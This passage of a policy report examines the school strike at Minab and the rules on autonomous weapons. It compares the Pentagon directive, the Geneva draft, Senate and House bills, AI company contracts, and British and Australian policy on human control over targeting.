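| Time to weigh it? | Years before the war, since the building could not move; the time spent at approval is unknown |
| Independent evidence? | Plenty existed, including the analyst's note, but nobody is known to have used it |
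| Power to refuse? | Yes, for CENTCOM's officers and commanders |
| Did refusals change outcomes? | No refusal is known, and the analyst's note changed nothing |

CENTCOM had more time to check its target at Minab than the crews had in the air defence cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and no way to find out what was approaching. CENTCOM was striking a fixed building in a campaign that it had started itself, and the evidence was publicly available. Just Security doubts that such old data could satisfy the legal duty to verify a target.

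### What an independent check would have shown

A current, commercially available satellite image would have shown a fence between the building and the base, along with public entrances and a playground. Public maps also marked the school. An analyst who entered the coordinates in one of them would probably have seen within a few minutes that something was wrong.

Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could make this comparison automatically for every target, using a service such as Google Maps, and refer any conflict to a person. If the software flagged 40 of 1,000 targets and an analyst spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take 20 hours, or one working day for three analysts. They could review fixed sites weeks before a campaign.

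If a public map shows a school at a site listed in the target database, the conflict is a good reason to get a new image. A new image of the Minab site would have supported the map. But a match with a school on a map should not automatically block a strike, because maps contain mistakes and an enemy could protect a missile depot by registering it as a school.

Software that compares old and new satellite images might also have failed to prevent the strike, although Albergotti's sources thought it could have. Such software looks for changes between two dates, and it might have found almost none between 2019 and 2026 because the building was already a school in 2019. It would have needed an image from before the conversion, or it would have had to compare the building's current appearance with its label in the database.

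By September CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. These changes could be an improvement if the software uses new imagery and public maps, and if officers have to resolve each discrepancy before a strike. Software that draws mainly on MIDB would have wrongly confirmed that the school in Minab was a naval base.

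## Attempts to write a stricter standard

Diplomats in Geneva, members of Congress and AI companies have all tried to set tighter limits than Directive 3000.09 does on what a military may leave to software. Under the directive, a weapon that senior officials have reviewed may select and attack targets that no person has seen. A stricter standard should therefore forbid something that could pass that review.

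### The compromise wording in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Many governments and campaigners wanted a rule requiring "meaningful human control". The United States preferred "appropriate" human judgment, the phrase in its directive.

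The negotiators' draft, known as the rolling text, combines the two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" makes it harder to argue that a decision taken hours before an attack is enough. But "context-appropriate" still lets a state argue that such a decision was enough in a particular context.

The May 2025 version of the draft covers weapons that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a person intervening in those tasks. It calls for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and for people to be able to intervene where the context requires it. The 2023 directive already requires the timeframe and area to fit the commander's intentions. Neither text sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres. The draft's outright prohibitions mostly concern weapons that nobody could use lawfully,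 which the law of war already forbids.

The draft would therefore forbid little that the directive permits, except perhaps some weapons that nobody can call back. Its main advantage would be that a treaty legally binds the states that join it, whereas the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has recommended much firmer rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons could be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, only in places without civilians, and only under effective human supervision. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, permits an autonomous weapon that targets people if it passes senior review.

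### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) explained beforehand that they would consider what could form the basis of an instrument on these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push for a binding treaty, to be negotiated within a year. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

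The CCW works by consensus, so a large majority was not enough to agree a mandate for a binding treaty. The attempt failed on 21 November after an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Before the conference, Bot Mutiny had reported that the United States was also trying to block binding rules. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also reports that the talks ended without a mandate for binding negotiations.

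Instead, the parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. This is a small advance, because the group's previous mandate was only to formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. The group can now draft the instrument itself, but any party can still block it.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without Russian or American consent, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would not change what the Pentagon may approve.

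### What the Senate committee would add

In the months after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the strike on the school in Minab, several members of Congress introduced bills on military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee included many of their ideas in its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June. Most of the wording came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to Arms Control Today.

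The Senate draft would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", while the directive's policy sentence requires only that weapons *allow* such judgment. The Senate's wording would make it easier to fault a commander who had a well-designed weapon but approved every target without looking.

The draft also requires systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had used this phrase in his bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The bill defines it as an operator's ability to understand the weapon, supervise it and intervene, according to Quiver Quantitative's summary, *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Because this definition concerns the operator's understanding and control of the weapon,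 an operator could meet it without knowing anything about the vehicle that the weapon is about to hit.

The committee's more specific requirements may matter more than either phrase. People must be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down. The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it, record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and have fail-safes that allow manual control. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

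Taken literally, the requirement for supervision would rule out a drone that has no radio link while it searches an area. The directive would permit such a drone after senior review. The requirement for records would be useful after a strike like the one in Minab, where outsiders still don't know what the reviewers saw. This requirement is harder to meet if the drone destroys itself on impact, because it would have to transmit its records first, and jamming might prevent that.

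The committee's draft contains one categorical ban, on using AI or autonomous technology for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A fixed rule is easier there because nuclear launches are extremely rare and very few people can order one. For other lethal force, the draft bans using the technology "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The scope of this second ban depends on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive also uses but doesn't define.

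Even so, putting the phrase into law would have some value. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June, and the Pentagon could drop the phrase from its own policy but not from a statute. The draft would also write the senior review into law. But it assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

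### The defence bill in December 2026

The House version is much weaker. Section 1513 ("Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems"), listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the content largely to the department. Since the president had already ordered an update, the section would add little beyond a list of topics.

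Neither version had become law by early December, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill on 14 July in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The vote to take up the bill was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its version eight days later by 216 to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026).

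On 3 December John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the bill had "come together" enough to pass if leaders could attach it to other legislation, and that the text could appear that weekend. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that leaders hope to combine it with a measure to keep the government funded after 11 December. For autonomous weapons, whether the bill passes matters less than whether it contains the Senate's requirements or the House's instruction to the Pentagon, because the House wording would let the department set its own standard.

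### Limits in company contracts

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance within the United States.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained the refusal in a public statement in late February. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. His main objection was that today's leading models are not reliable enough for this. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine.

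The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on military systems. The president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published part of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. For testing, the contract cites Directive 3000.09. That directive doesn't require human control of every autonomous weapon, so the clause forbids little that the directive permits. If the Pentagon approves a weapon that selects its own targets, department policy doesn't require human control over each selection, and the restriction may never apply.

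Two other parts of OpenAI's arrangement could be stricter in practice. The company said the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract. It also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. A drone without a radio link therefore could not use the models, but a headquarters could still use them to help choose what the drone attacks.

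The case against Anthropic's position is that elected governments, not suppliers, should make military policy. A company that can withdraw permission during a war has power that voters never gave it. In Anthropic's favour, a manufacturer usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does and may reasonably refuse to sell it for a use it considers unsafe. But even a strict contract limits only one supplier's product. The Pentagon has other AI suppliers, and a small image-recognition program on a drone may not come from a large AI laboratory.

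### British and Australian wording

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under its 2022 defence AI policy, this could mean real-time supervision, or control through the limits people set on a system's operation. This explanation is clearer than anything in the American directive, but it expressly allows coarse direction to count as human involvement.

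Australia prefers to describe a "system of control". In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, it listed controls at each stage, from legal review and design through testing and training to the orders for a particular operation. This approach covers decisions made long before an attack, which can also cause mistakes. In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado because its criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. But a country could have many controls without requiring anyone to look at the target at any point.

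### A six-hour order

Suppose a commander launches a group of armed drones with the order "strike air-defence vehicles in this valley for six hours". Each drone can recognise such vehicles and attack one without approval. The order specifies a class of target, an area and a duration, but no particular vehicle.

| Text | Drones with a working radio link | Drones with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Permitted after senior review | Permitted after senior review |
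| Geneva draft | Probably permitted | Depends on what the context requires |
| ICRC recommendations | Permitted if people supervise the drones and no civilians are in the valley | Forbidden |
| Senate committee's draft | Permitted if the drones also meet the other requirements, such as keeping records | Probably forbidden |
| Anthropic's restriction | Forbidden if its model picks the vehicles | The same |
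| OpenAI's contract | Permitted where Pentagon policy doesn't require human control | Its model could not run on the drones |
| British policy | Permitted, since the order sets limits | Probably permitted |
| Australian approach | Depends on the controls at every stage | The same |

The Geneva draft does little to restrict this order because the order already limits the type of target, the area and the time, which is most of what the draft requires. These limits narrow a coarse direction, but they don't require anyone to look at a vehicle before a drone hits it.

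The danger of the order depends on facts that most of these texts leave to judgment. Suppose 30 farm lorries an hour drive through the valley, and the software mistakes one lorry in 100 for an air-defence vehicle. Over six hours, 180 lorries pass. If drones are available throughout, they would attack 1.8 lorries on average, and the chance of their attacking at least one is about 84 per cent. If the order lasted one hour, that chance would be 26 per cent. If the valley had no civilian traffic, a six-hour order would put no lorries at risk.

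Six one-hour orders would expose the same 180 lorries as one six-hour order, so shorter orders would help only if the commander looked at the valley again before each renewal. The commander could then decline to renew after an hour of heavy traffic. Under the six-hour order, with no radio link, a commander who learned in the second hour that families were fleeing through the valley could do nothing about the drones already in the air.

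### Software that only recommends targets

Suppose the commander types the same order into a planning program such as Maven. The program lists eleven vehicles, an officer approves all eleven in two minutes, and aircraft bomb them. Most of the stricter texts would not affect this attack.

The Geneva draft does not apply because it covers weapons that act without human intervention, and the officer intervened. Anthropic's restriction does not apply either, because a person stayed in the loop, as in the reported use of its model through Maven in the Iran campaign. OpenAI's contract also reserves other high-stakes decisions for people where the same laws and policies require human approval, but the officer's approval would meet that requirement.

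The *HALO Act Text* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, defines an autonomous weapon more broadly, as one that "can identify, select, or engage targets" without further human intervention. Because of the "or", a weapon that only identified targets by itself would be covered, even if a person then selected one. But the definition is still limited to weapon systems, so a program on a headquarters server could fall outside it, as it does under the directive. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, similarly concerns autonomous lethal weapons "without human involvement", which would not describe a target list that an officer approves.

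The Senate committee's draft comes closer because it covers military AI as well as weapons, and its requirement for human judgment would apply to planning attacks. But it doesn't specify how much judgment the officer must exercise over those eleven vehicles. Of these proposals, only the separate bipartisan bill on verifying AI-generated targets with a non-AI source would clearly require the officer to do more than read the list and approve it. That bill would need careful wording because an old database entry typed in by a person is also a non-AI source, and an entry of that kind was the problem in Minab.

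### Flexible standards and fixed minimums

The best argument for a flexible standard is that fixed rules often don't suit the circumstances. A one-hour limit would be too long in a valley full of lorries and needlessly short over an empty stretch of sea. A rule that every drone must have a working link would let the enemy make a drone unlawful to use, or force it to abandon its attack, by jamming the link. States that reject the rules, as Russia probably would, could gain an advantage over those that follow them.

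But a commander can hardly breach a standard that depends entirely on the commander's own view of the context. An officer who approved the six-hour order for the busy valley could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment, and nothing in the directive would prove the officer wrong.

A minimum could instead limit the risk and let the hours vary. For example, the Pentagon might require that the expected number of civilian vehicles wrongly attacked under an order to search an area be below 0.1, in addition to the existing legal duties. In the busy valley, this would allow an order of less than 20 minutes, or one of six hours if the software misidentified fewer than one lorry in 1,800. In an empty valley, it would allow six hours with the original software. It would also let a force keep using drones without a link where there are few civilians.

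This rule would depend on error rates that militaries often don't know in combat, where weather, smoke and decoys can make the software less accurate. A commander could also underestimate the traffic, but would have to write down the estimate, which investigators could later compare with what happened. Officials may also dislike the rule because they would have to state in advance how many mistaken attacks they are willing to accept.

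A minimum standard is easier to write for targets that software recommends before an attack. Staff can check a building days before launch, so jamming and short warning times don't weaken the case for requiring recent, independent evidence about each fixed site.
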